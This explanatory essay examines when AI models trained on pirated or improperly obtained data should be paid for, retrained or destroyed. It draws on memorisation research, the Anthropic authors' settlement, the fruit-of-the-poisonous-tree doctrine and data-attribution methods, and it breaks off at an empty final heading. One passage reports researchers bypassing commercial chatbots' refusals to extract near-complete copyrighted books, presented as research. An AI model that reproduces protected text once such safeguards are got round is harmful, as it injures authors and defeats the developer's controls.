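# When Should AI Models Trained on Improperly Obtained Data Be Destroyed or Retrained?

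## What remains in a model after its training data are deleted

An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Companies train the largest models on enormous quantities of books, websites, photographs and recordings. Some of this material is tainted data, meaning training data that someone took, kept or used in breach of a law, a contract or a promise to the people concerned.

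A court that finds such a breach can order the company to delete the data. If the data were a stolen customer list, deleting it would more or less solve the problem. But Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *The Deletion Remedy* that a model keeps working after its training data are deleted. For that reason, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered some companies since 2019 to destroy their models too. Lawyers call this remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. Whether it makes sense depends first on what a model keeps from its data.

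### How training turns data into weights

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a supply chain in which creative works become data, data become a training dataset, and a training algorithm turns the dataset into a model. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced the early steps at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a suit by book authors. Anthropic made a working copy of each book it selected, removed headers and page numbers, and converted the text into tokens, which are short sequences of characters, each with its own number in a dictionary.

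Then training proper begins. The weights, which are the numbers inside the model that determine what it does, start at more or less random values. The training software feeds in a run of tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software compares these probabilities with the token that really did come next in the book and shifts each weight by a tiny amount, in whichever direction would have made the right token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Any one weight therefore ends up at

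final value = starting value + shift 1 + shift 2 + … + shift *n*

where each shift comes from a small batch of text and also depends on where the earlier shifts had left all the other weights.

The developer saves the final values in a separate file. When a user types a question, the software does arithmetic with those values without opening the books again. Deleting the books therefore doesn't undo any of the shifts they caused. An engineer also can't subtract one author's share. Even with a log of every shift, the result would be wrong, because later shifts would have been different without the earlier ones. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Amazon's cloud division, gives the same difficulty as a reason why a developer cannot "just delete the data".

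### Passages, facts about people, and general skill

The most concrete thing a model can keep is a passage it can reproduce. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. Memorisation means that the model's weights encode a piece of the training data in some form, and extraction means that the model produces that piece as output. A model can therefore have memorised text that no one has found a way to extract.

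A model can also keep facts about people and the ability to draw inferences about them. For example, a model trained on leaked letters from a clinic might later give a patient's diagnosis in wording that appears in none of the letters, so a search for copied text would miss it. The harm can also reach people outside the dataset, because a system trained on one group's photographs can recognise faces or guess traits in another's. Wilf-Townsend cites work by the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman on these inferential harms as one reason why deleting data alone may be inadequate.

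A model retains general skill after its training data are deleted. Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic valued books like the plaintiffs' for their "good writing", and that Claude's output showed grammar, composition and style that the model had distilled from thousands of works. No single author's contribution to that skill is visible, but the books still had monetary value to Anthropic. Alsup noted that the company could have trained its models without such books, or without any books, had it spent more on staff writers, engineers and electricity.

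### How much text survives

Researchers can test for passages more directly than for the other residues. If a model continues a book word for word for long enough, the text must be in the weights, because chance cannot explain the match. In a note, Cooper gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, about 37 words. The threshold matters in court. Cooper wrote the note after would-be plaintiffs asked about a paper that counted matches of only five words, which is short enough for common English phrases to match by chance.

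In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. They drew half of the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including bestsellers and books by authors who were suing Meta. Starting roughly every ten characters, they took a 100-token passage, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

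That probability is the product of the probabilities of 50 tokens, so a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would complete the passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 50). The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. As a check, they ran the test on books published after the models were trained, and the only passages that met this threshold were copyright notices and popular quotations.

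Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were some very large exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised perhaps 0.6% of the passages in Books3 overall, yet the passages that passed the test covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model wrote out a near-exact copy of the whole book when given its first few words. Coverage was below 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers suing Meta. Training choices also mattered. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other developers had memorised about 4% and 6%.

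Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their makers add safeguards against reciting books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four 2025 chatbots on thirteen books, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. When simply asked to continue the text, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused. After bypassing the refusals, the researchers recovered 95.8% from Claude and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most experiments yielded 10% or less, and the high figures come from the best single runs under differing settings, so they can't be used to rank the four systems.

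The Claude figure helps interpret the record in the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which showed no infringing text reaching users because Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the public. Judge Alsup assumed that the model itself held compressed copies, and filtering output does not remove them from the weights.

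Exact-match tests probably undercount the text a model has memorized. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports one passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing word for word, but an 86% chance of reproducing within five small edits. Neither kind of test measures the skills a model gained from a text. *Sandman Slim* is barely present as text in any of the models, but it may still have shifted their weights towards better dialogue.

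### Wrongs in taking data and wrongs in using them

Developers come by tainted data in several ways:

- Piracy. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, most of them from two online collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi).
- Deception of users. The FTC made the photo app Everalbum give up what one commissioner called "the fruits of its deception".
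- Missing consent. In 2023 US authorities accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and undermining their parents' requests to delete them.
- Breach of contract. A hospital might license scans to a company for research only, and the company might then train a commercial product on them.
- Theft of trade secrets. An engineer might leave for a rival and take along a private dataset that the old employer had spent years compiling.

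Piracy is a wrong in acquiring data. The company in the hospital example acquired its scans properly but used them wrongly, and the complaint in the Alexa case was about keeping recordings. A developer can be at fault on one of these points but not another, as Anthropic was. Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that training on the books was fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without the owner's permission. He held that buying printed books and scanning them was also fair use, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. A good purpose later did not excuse the piracy, because whoever copies a textbook from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop". Alsup also ruled that Anthropic's later purchase of some of the same books did not undo its liability for taking them, though it might affect the damages,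 as Fortune (2025) reported.

Ross, a legal research startup that has since closed, used another publisher's editorial work to train a search tool for court opinions. In autumn 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this training was not fair use, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). The judges made clear that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost at once, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports.

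The remedy depends partly on whether the training itself was unlawful or only the way the data were obtained. Making the weights was itself a wrong if the training was unlawful. But if only obtaining the data was unlawful, that wrong was complete before training began, and anyone who wants the model destroyed has to explain why the model should count as part of it.

### Remedies from payment to destruction

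The authors' case against Anthropic ended with the two mildest remedies, payment and data deletion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved a payment of $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic must also destroy the pirated libraries and the copies it made from them. It must do so within 30 days of final judgment, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The authors gave up their claims over past copying and training, but they kept any claims over the models' outputs and granted no licence for future training.

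The settlement did not require Anthropic to change any model. That may be less lenient than it looks, because Anthropic certified that it had used nothing from LibGen or PiLiMi in any commercial model, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) by Lieff Cabraser, the authors' law firm. The Associated Press, however, reported in ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) that Anthropic had used pirated copies to train Claude. Judge Alsup found that Anthropic had trained various models on parts of these collections, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether those included commercial models, because the company had taken back a spreadsheet showing which data went into which model.

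Harsher remedies reach further into the model:

| Remedy | What the developer must do | What stays in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Compensate the people it wronged | Everything |
| Deletion of the data | Destroy the files, so that no later model can train on them | Everything |
| Limits on use | Filter the output, or keep the model out of certain products | Everything, though users may no longer reach it |
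| Unlearning | Adjust the finished weights to suppress what the data contributed | Uncertain; it depends on the method |
| Retraining | Train a new model without the tainted data | Only what the remaining data supply |
| Destruction | Delete the weights | Nothing, so the skill that came from lawful data goes too |

This order is approximate, since a payment of $1.5 billion harms a company more than losing a small model it can rebuild in a weekend. Retraining may also change less than the injured party expects. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper and colleagues found that the model could complete a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These passages were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from other sources.

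Destruction is still possible. Courts have ordered the destruction of bootleg DVDs, and Cooper and colleagues argue that they could do the same to a model that contains infringing copies. The FTC's orders go further and cover anything that originated "in whole or in part" from the improperly obtained data. Wilf-Townsend objects that such a rule could require destroying a valuable model over data that contributed almost nothing to it. The same pirated book can be almost wholly recoverable from one model and leave no readable trace in another, so knowing that a developer broke the law is not enough to choose between payment, retraining and destruction. That choice should also depend on facts about the data, the model and the developer.

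## The rule against derivative evidence, and whether it can apply to models

American criminal courts have dealt with a similar problem for about a century. If police search an office illegally and find a letter, a judge will often keep the letter out of the trial under the exclusionary rule. If the letter leads police to a witness they would not otherwise have found, the judge may also exclude the witness's testimony. Lawyers call such testimony derivative evidence, or "fruit of the poisonous tree", because police obtained it only through an earlier illegal act. A model trained on improperly obtained data looks like derivative evidence, since the developer got it through an earlier wrong and still has it after giving up the data.

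### Silverthorne, Nardone and Wong Sun

The rule against derivative evidence goes back to *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. U.S.* (1920), a U.S. Supreme Court case that arose from a raid on a lumber company. Federal officers arrested Frederick Silverthorne and his father at their homes. While the two men were in custody, other officials went to the company's office without legal authority and took all the papers they could find. A judge made the government return the originals, but by then it had photographs and copies. Prosecutors used what they had learned to write a new indictment, then subpoenaed the same originals. When the company refused to hand them over, the trial court fined it $250 and ordered Frederick Silverthorne to jail until he complied.

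The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that evidence acquired in a forbidden way "shall not be used at all", in a passage that Justice William Brennan later quoted in *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963). Holmes added that the facts did not become "sacred and inaccessible", because the government could still prove them if it learned of them from an independent source. A developer that deletes a pirated library but keeps the weights is in much the same position as the government when it kept its photographs.

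Justice Felix Frankfurter introduced the metaphor of the poisonous tree in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nardone v. United States* (1939). Federal agents had tapped telephones in violation of the Communications Act of 1934, and the Court had already overturned the defendants' convictions once because prosecutors had used the intercepted calls as evidence. At the second trial, the judge refused to let the defendants ask how else the government had used the calls. Frankfurter held that the judge should have let them ask. He reasoned that banning only direct use of the calls would "invite the very methods" that Congress had condemned.

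Frankfurter also saw that a clever lawyer can connect almost anything to an illegal wiretap. But he wrote that the connection may become "so attenuated as to dissipate the taint". Under his order of proof, the accused must first prove the illegal tapping, and then that "a substantial portion" of the case grew out of it. The government may then try to show that its evidence had an independent origin.

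In *Wong Sun*, the Court had to decide how much of a longer chain of evidence to exclude. Federal narcotics agents in San Francisco arrested a man carrying heroin in 1959, and he told them he had bought some from a laundry owner called "Blackie Toy". About four hours later, agents broke into a laundry run by James Wah Toy, without a warrant or enough evidence to get one, and handcuffed him in the bedroom where his wife and child had been sleeping. Toy said a man named Johnny had heroin at a house on Eleventh Avenue. The agents went there, and Johnny Yee handed over almost an ounce. Yee said Toy and another man had brought it to him, and Toy identified the other man as Wong Sun. The agents arrested Wong Sun. Several days after his release, he came back voluntarily and made a statement.

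The justices excluded what Toy had said in the bedroom. They also excluded the heroin as evidence against him, because the prosecutor had admitted that the agents wouldn't have found it without Toy's help. But they allowed Wong Sun's statement, since his release and voluntary return had weakened its link to the arrest. Brennan asked whether the police had found the evidence by "exploitation of that illegality" or by sufficiently different means. He declined to apply a but-for test, which would exclude everything the police could not have found without acting illegally.

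Brennan's refusal to use a pure but-for test matters for models because leaving one book out of training would change nearly every weight at least slightly. Under such a test, a single pirated novel would taint the entire model. The FTC's "in whole or in part" orders come close to a but-for test.

The Court now recognises three exceptions to the rule on derivative evidence:

- Attenuation lets in evidence whose link to the illegal act has become too weak to justify exclusion, as the Court explained further in *Brown v. Illinois* (1975) and *Utah v. Strieff* (2016).
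- Independent source lets in evidence that the police in fact also obtained by a lawful route unconnected with the illegal act, which was the issue in *Murray v. United States* (1988).
- Inevitable discovery lets in evidence that the police would have found lawfully even if the illegal act had not occurred, and the Court adopted it in *Nix v. Williams* (1984).

### What exclusion is for, and what it costs

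The Court excludes evidence mainly to deter illegal searches. Police have less reason to search illegally if they know that a judge will throw out whatever they find. But exclusion also lets some guilty people go free, and in recent decades the Court has given that drawback great weight.

In *United States v. Alberto Leon* (1984), officers reasonably relied on a search warrant signed by a magistrate, but courts later found too little evidence to support the warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court let prosecutors use what the officers had found, because officers who follow a warrant are doing nothing that needs to be deterred. According to the official summary of the decision, excluding evidence is a "judicially created remedy" whose costs and benefits judges should weigh, and it should be reserved for violations that are substantial and deliberate.

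In *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), police had a valid warrant but entered a house too soon after announcing themselves. The Court again refused to exclude the evidence and called suppression "our last resort, not our first impulse".

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Herring v. United States* (2009). An officer arrested Bennie Dean Herring on a warrant that police records wrongly listed as outstanding because of another police employee's bookkeeping error. Both sides agreed that the arrest was unlawful, but the Court still allowed the contraband found on him as evidence. According to FindLaw's summary, courts can exclude evidence only if the police conduct was "sufficiently deliberate that exclusion can meaningfully deter it" and bad enough for the deterrence to justify excluding the evidence. The test is objective, so a judge doesn't need to determine what the officers privately believed.

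Four justices disagreed. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued for a broader exclusionary rule, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Hands Down Herring v. United States* reported. Her dissent compared exclusion to employers' liability for their employees' mistakes. Her reasoning was that police departments that might lose evidence will take better care of their databases, just as employers who might have to pay will supervise people more carefully. The argument applies easily to a developer that downloads huge datasets without checking where they came from. Even if nobody there decided to break the law, the threat of losing a model could persuade the company to keep better records.

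The rule also applies only to wrongs by the state. Holmes noted in *Silverthorne* that the case did not involve "the wrongful act of a stranger", and a year later, in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Court let federal prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen. The rule seldom applies in civil cases. In *United States v. Janis* (1976), the Court let federal tax officials use evidence in a civil case although city police had seized it under a defective warrant. Finally, only the person wronged can object. In *Wong Sun*, prosecutors could not use the heroin from Yee's bedroom against Toy, but they could use it against Wong Sun because taking it had not invaded his privacy.

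### How far the comparison holds

An AI developer is usually a private company facing a civil claim, so the exclusionary rule does not apply to it directly. Authors and regulators who invoke it are arguing by analogy. Some differences between evidence and models would matter a great deal to a rule based on deterrence, while others would hardly matter.

Private developers may be easier to deter than the police, because a company that loses a model bears the loss itself, while an officer who searches illegally may lose nothing when the prosecution fails. But a company can also pay damages. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), which extended the exclusionary rule to state courts, the justices relied partly on the failure of other remedies against the police. That reason is weaker against a developer that has just paid $1.5 billion to authors. If damages are enough to deter the company, the court doesn't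 need to order destruction.

A more important difference is that destroying a model is a broader sanction than excluding evidence. Excluding evidence prevents one use of it against one person, and the police can keep investigating by lawful means. The Court said in *Nix* that exclusion should put the police in the same position they would have been in without the misconduct, not a worse one. Destroying a model ends every use by every user, including uses unrelated to the wrong. It also destroys whatever the developer built from lawful data. The closest counterpart to excluding evidence is therefore an order that leaves the developer with the counterfactual model, the one it would have had if it had never used the tainted data. Producing that model usually requires retraining.

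Evidence also comes in separate pieces. The justices in *Wong Sun* could exclude Toy's words and admit Wong Sun's statement. A judge can't divide a model's weights this way, because the pirated books and the lawful ones changed the same weights. The reasons for deterring piracy are just as strong, but exclusion would also discard what the model learned from the lawful books, and under *Leon* and *Herring* courts weigh such losses against the benefit of deterrence.

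The rule that only the person wronged can object to evidence matters much less. It weakens deterrence, since police may search one person's home illegally to convict someone else. A regulator such as the FTC can act for everyone a developer has wronged, so a rule for models need not copy this limit. Private lawsuits raise a different problem, because a judge can't ban a model for one author and leave it available to everyone else. If each author could demand destruction, the owner of one book could threaten a model trained on millions of books and ask for far more than that book contributed.

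### Why intellectual property law mostly lacks such a rule

Copyright and patent courts have faced this problem for decades without AI. Lemley (2017), in *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law*, looked at people who infringe a right while making something that does not itself infringe. For example, a scientist might use a patented microscope without permission and discover a new drug. The drug isn't covered by the microscope patent, but the scientist might never have found it without the microscope. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, found that the answer depends heavily on which right the person infringed:

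| Right | What the owner can claim from a later product that does not itself infringe |
|---|---|
| Trade secret | Often the profits, and sometimes a temporary ban on sales |
| Patent | No ban on the product, but possibly a royalty based on its value |
| Copyright | Generally nothing |
| Trademark | Largely nothing |

Trade secret law comes closest to the criminal rule. In *Smith v. Dravo Corp.* (1953), a company learned a rival's secrets while negotiating to buy the rival, and then entered the market. It used the rival's confidential patent applications to work out which designs to avoid. The court held the company liable although its product was not simply a copy. Courts can also order a "head-start" injunction, which keeps a product off the market for the amount of time the theft saved its maker. If Benjamin steals Anne's secret and gets to market a year early, a court can make him wait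 a year.

Patent courts let competitors study a patented product and design around it, but they have sometimes based damages on later products. Lemley describes a case in which a jury awarded Monsanto $1 billion because DuPont had used Monsanto's patented soybeans in research, although DuPont had not yet sold any product of its own. Copyright courts limit liability more strictly. A software company may copy a rival's program to work out how to make a compatible one, and courts won't ban or penalise the finished program if it contains none of the original.

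One reason to stop there is that the effects of an act can continue indefinitely. Lemley imagines a car accident that makes someone miss work, which loses the employer a contract, which lowers its share price, which gives a retired shareholder a heart attack. The careless driver is not liable for the heart attack, even if each event caused the next. The second reason, specific to intellectual property, is that giving an author control over someone else's non-infringing work reduces that person's reward for making it. It probably also does little to encourage the author, who could seldom have foreseen the later work.

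Lemley would therefore extend remedies to non-infringing products only after looking at "two, maybe three factors":

- How much did the defendant add? The more valuable the new contribution, the less willing a court should be to ban the product or take its profits.
- Was the infringement deliberate? Courts can steer deliberate infringers towards buying a licence, but someone who doesn't know about a right can't negotiate for it.
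- How hard is the infringement to detect? If most infringers escape, those who are caught should face stronger remedies.

Lemley worries that owners could easily turn part of the third factor into a complaint that they deserve more money, so he would limit that part to infringement that is hard to discover. On these factors, trade secret law is right to have a broad rule, because stealing a secret takes at least negligence and thieves usually use what they steal in secret.

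Detection matters because having to give back the gain doesn't deter a developer that expects to get away with breaking the law. If a developer saves an amount *g* by breaking the law and has a probability *p* of having to pay, the payment must exceed *g*/*p* to make lawbreaking unprofitable on average. If lawful copies had cost $30 each, Anthropic would have paid about $210 million for the seven million books it pirated. Its $1.5 billion settlement was roughly seven times as much, enough to deter a company that expected at least a one-in-seven chance of having to pay it. The estimate is rough, since the pirated collections contained duplicates and Anthropic would also have had to scan the books it bought. But it suggests that payment can sometimes deter piracy without a court having to order the model destroyed or retrained.

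Many large models would score high on all three factors, even though the factors favor different outcomes. A developer may have deliberately downloaded pirated books and trained on them in secret, but also added an enormous amount of lawful data and engineering. In such a case, Lemley would let the copyright owners recover the value they contributed, but not stop the sale of the whole product. He is less protective of a defendant that added little, such as a company that trained a small model almost entirely on a rival's stolen dataset.

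His framework also assumes that the final product does not infringe. Some models may not meet that condition, because their weights contain recoverable copies of whole books. If a court finds an author's novel inside a model, the author can claim that the model itself infringes, without relying on the fruit of the poisonous tree doctrine. The doctrine matters most when a model has improved from training on a book but nobody can extract the text.

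### Models trained on other models

The gain can also pass from one model to another. A developer might train a first model on pirated novels, have it write millions of new stories, filter out anything that resembles the originals, and train a second model on the rest. The second model has never processed the novels, but it may have learned a good deal from them. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) call this copyright laundering in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*.

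Laundering works, they argue, because of how authors prove copying. An author normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. After several generations of models, any similarity may look like coincidence, and the author cannot see the training records. Other legal tools don't help much. Claims against someone for assisting infringement require an identifiable infringement by somebody else, copyright does not protect an author's style, and a general summary of the training data would not show what passed from one model to the next. Mukherjee and Chang therefore propose a version of the poisonous tree rule with four steps:

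1. A court finds that a developer infringed copyright in training a model, with no defence such as fair use.
2. The author shows that a later model is "principally derived" from that model.
3. The court presumes that the later model is tainted.
4. The later model's developer can rebut the presumption by proving that the model has a clean lineage or that the taint is gone.

A later model is principally derived if its developer started from the earlier model's weights, merged them into it, or used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It also counts as principally derived if its training set contains a "material portion" of text from the earlier model. If the earlier model influenced only one separable component, the presumption can apply to that component alone. The presumption would not normally apply when a company adjusts a lawfully trained model with its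 own licensed documents.

The developer would prove a clean lineage by producing lists of its datasets and licences, and a record of which models it had built from which. It could prove that the taint is gone by retraining from scratch or using an unlearning method, and independent auditors would check the result. If it proved neither, the court would choose from a range of remedies and reserve destruction for exceptional cases.

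The order of proof closely follows Frankfurter's in *Nardone*, where the accused first had to show an illegal act and its substantial effect. Shifting the burden to the developer after that makes sense because the developer knows what it trained on, and an author would otherwise have to prove that no clean source exists. American patent law similarly shifts the burden for secret manufacturing processes. Once the patent owner has made an initial showing, the manufacturer has to prove that it used a different process.

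The first step is harder to defend. Mukherjee and Chang treat a model as poisonous if its developer got the training data unlawfully, even if the training had an acceptable purpose, and they rely partly on Bartz v. Anthropic. But in that case Judge Alsup condemned the pirated library, not the training. Under his reasoning, a court could find piracy without finding that the model came from unlawful training, and the presumption would not apply. A settlement before final judgment may also leave the court with no finding that the training was unlawful.

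Requiring an earlier court finding also leaves a way around the rule. As Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge, a judgment against one developer binds only that developer and others with a close legal connection to it. Suppose a court rules against a company whose model an unrelated start-up has already distilled. The start-up did not take part in the first case, so the author would probably have to prove the original infringement again, this time against a defendant that may never have seen the training data. This gives companies that want to launder copyrighted works a reason to have an unrelated company hold the second model.

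The two ways of rebutting the presumption also match the criminal exceptions only partly. Mukherjee and Chang compare a clean lineage to an independent source, which works well. They compare removal of the taint to attenuation, but the link in *Wong Sun* weakened because Wong Sun went home and later chose to return, not because anyone removed anything. Under their proposal, a developer whose model is only distantly related to the first one has to argue that it isn't principally derived at all. Suppose each model gets 60% of its training data from the one before. Only about 22% of the fourth model's data (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) would trace back to the first through this chain, yet each model could count as principally derived from its predecessor and pass the taint on in full.

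They also have no exception like inevitable discovery, so a developer could not rebut the presumption by showing that it would have bought the same books the following week.

Critics may also worry that the rule would discourage developers from building new models, particularly small firms that can't afford to keep detailed records. Mukherjee and Chang answer that developers would switch to lawful data, as the music industry moved to licensed streaming after courts stopped the file-sharing service Napster. They add that small firms already suffer from legal uncertainty. Their answer is plausible for future models, but a start-up can't go back and collect records that another company never kept.

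### Whether Lemley's factors still work for AI

Mukherjee and Chang considered using Lemley's factors but decided that recursive training made them unworkable. They argue that state of mind is hard to establish when many people and automated systems share the decisions. A model has no guilty intention, and a large company may not have a single shared one, but people still choose to download a pirate library or distil a particular model. Courts can examine the messages and instructions those people left, and could use an objective test like the one in *Herring*. Mukherjee and Chang themselves consider culpability when they discuss remedies, since they would reserve destruction for cases such as wilful and continued infringement and would reduce damages for innocent infringers.

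Their argument about detection is stronger, but it supports Lemley more than it undermines him. They say that it may be impossible to find the original works in a model several generations later, and Lemley already treats that difficulty as a reason for wider remedies. The difficulty strongly supports making the developer produce its records, but it gives little reason to stop asking how likely detection was.

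They also think it would be too speculative to compare what one source contributed with everything the later developer added. That is a serious objection, because a general-purpose model can have thousands of uses that nobody foresaw during training. Yet a judge can't decide whether one model is principally derived from another without making a similar comparison. Mukherjee and Chang ask for a "material portion" of the training data, or a contribution that was important in some other way, but they give no percentage, so two judges with the same complete training records could disagree about whether the presumption applied.

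## Measuring how much of a model comes from the tainted data

Before a court can treat a model as the fruit of tainted data, a judge must decide how strong the link between the data and the model has to be, and an engineer must then measure how strong that link is.

### Three thresholds

The FTC's "in whole or in part" wording sets a very low threshold, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule. Under it, one unlawfully used 500-word blog post could lead to the destruction of a model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens. The post would supply about one token in every 20 billion. The rule is at least easy to apply, because a regulator only has to prove that the post was in the training set.

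Mukherjee and Chang proposed a "principally derived" test for later models, which a court could adapt to raw data. The judge would consider both how much of the training set was tainted and whether the tainted part gave the model a core ability. Mukherjee and Chang compare this to how copyright courts decide whether someone has taken a substantial part of a work, where a short passage can count if it is important enough.

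A court could instead require proof that the model would not have its value without the tainted data. This test comes closest to disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up only the gains caused by the wrong. Wilf-Townsend explains that American courts let the claimant offer "a reasonable approximation" of the gain, so long as the profits are not too remote from the wrong. He would have a judge begin with rough estimates of what the model is worth and how much of that worth comes from the unlawful data. For example, a judge can be confident that John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* doesn't contribute a significant fraction of GPT-4's value, even though nobody can say exactly how much it contributes.

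The thresholds come apart in cases like these:

| Threshold | One pirated novel in a general chatbot | A lawful model adapted with a small stolen dataset that provides its main selling point | A model trained mostly on pirated texts that the developer also held lawfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In whole or in part" | Met | Met | Met |
| "Principally derived" | Not met | Probably met | Met |
| No such value without the data | Not met | Met | Not met |

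The stolen dataset might be less than a thousandth of the adapted model's training data, so counting tokens would give the wrong answer. The court needs a way to measure how much the stolen data improved the model.

### Leave-one-out value

The most direct way is to train the model again without the tainted data and compare the results:

leave-one-out value of T = v(D) − v(D without T)

Here *v* is the model's performance, D is all the training data and T is the tainted part. If the original model scores 80 on a test and a model retrained without T scores 77, T added 3 points. Engineers call this an ablation. It takes a complete training run for each disputed source, which is hardly practical for the largest models.

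Chance also affects the result. Achille and colleagues note that retraining the same model on the same data can produce noticeably different behaviour. If scores typically vary by 0.3 points between identical runs, an engineer would need roughly 200 runs with the tainted data and 200 without it to tell an effect of 0.06 points from chance.

A similar number came up in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. An expert for Meta said that a single book affected performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise", as quoted in a blog post by Vincent. Meta (2025) argued in a brief that any individual book contributes negligibly to performance, and that the authors' books therefore had no significant value as training data.

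This may well be true of one book, but the whole pirated library could still have been valuable. If each of 100,000 books added 0.0001 points, no experiment could detect the effect of any one book, yet together they would add 10 points. A court that tested the books one at a time would find that none of them made a difference. To measure what the developer gained, it should test the effect of removing all the tainted data at once.

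### Shapley values and influence functions

The Shapley value is a way to divide credit for a joint result. To calculate it for training data, an engineer adds the data sources one at a time, retrains the model after each addition, and records how much each source raised performance. The engineer repeats this for every possible order and averages the results for each source. Doing this exactly requires training a model on every combination of sources. Twenty sources have 2^20 combinations, or just over a million, so in practice engineers try only a sample of the orders or use much smaller models.

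Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They estimate what would happen if the developer removed one training example from a dataset of *n* examples:

change in error on a test question ≈ (1/*n*) × g(test) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

Each *g* measures how the error on one piece of text would change if each weight changed slightly. H measures how the slope of the total training error changes as the weights change. If a training example and a test question push the weights in similar directions, removing the example will probably make the model worse at answering the question. For a model with 70 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries, so engineers have to approximate it.

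The formula also assumes that removing the example moves the weights only slightly, and that training had settled at a low point of the error. In 2023, Achille and colleagues wrote that these estimates fail on large deep networks, because training is complicated and the error has many peaks and valleys. Newer methods may do better, but Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, point out that researchers typically study attribution on their own smaller models, and such studies can't show how much a source matters in a commercial system. An expert who brings an influence score to court should at least show that the same method correctly predicted the results of real retraining on comparable models.

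### Two sources with the same content

The choice of measure matters most when the developer obtained the same material from two sources. In the *Kadrey* case, all the plaintiffs' books were in Books3 and also in databases that Meta downloaded from Anna's Archive, a compilation of pirate libraries. Removing only one of these collections would have left the books in the training data.

Suppose sources A and B hold exactly the same content. A model trained on A, B, or both scores 10, and a model trained on nothing scores 0.

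| Calculation | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| Add A first, then B | 10 | 0 |
| Add B first, then A | 0 | 10 |
| Shapley value (average of the two orders) | 5 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out value | 0 | 0 |

When two sources of training data are interchangeable, leave-one-out gives neither any credit, because removing just one doesn't change the model's performance. Yet the model would be useless if both were removed. Shapley values give each source half the credit. The choice of measure therefore determines whether replaceable data count as a cause of the model's performance. Influence functions approximate leave-one-out, so they also tend to give duplicated text little credit.

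If A and B are both pirated, the leave-one-out result would make an absurd legal rule, because a developer could escape liability by pirating everything twice. Tort law has a similar problem when two careless people each start a fire and either fire alone would have burned down the house, and courts hold both liable. For a model, the simplest solution is to treat A and B as a single tainted source and remove them together, which gives a value of 10.

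The answer changes if the developer bought B lawfully. The counterfactual model, trained only on B, would also score 10, so the developer gained nothing by pirating A, and leave-one-out correctly gives A a value of 0. Taking away half the model's value based on the Shapley result would go beyond disgorgement, because the developer would have had that value anyway. Shapley values are more useful for dividing a royalty among several owners who all deserve a share.

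Even then, the result for the same model depends on how the court divides up the data. Suppose the developer has two pirated copies and one lawful copy of the same material. If the court counts three sources, each gets 3.3 points, so the pirated copies get 6.7 in total. If it counts the pirated copies as one source, they get 5.

### What pirated books added to real models

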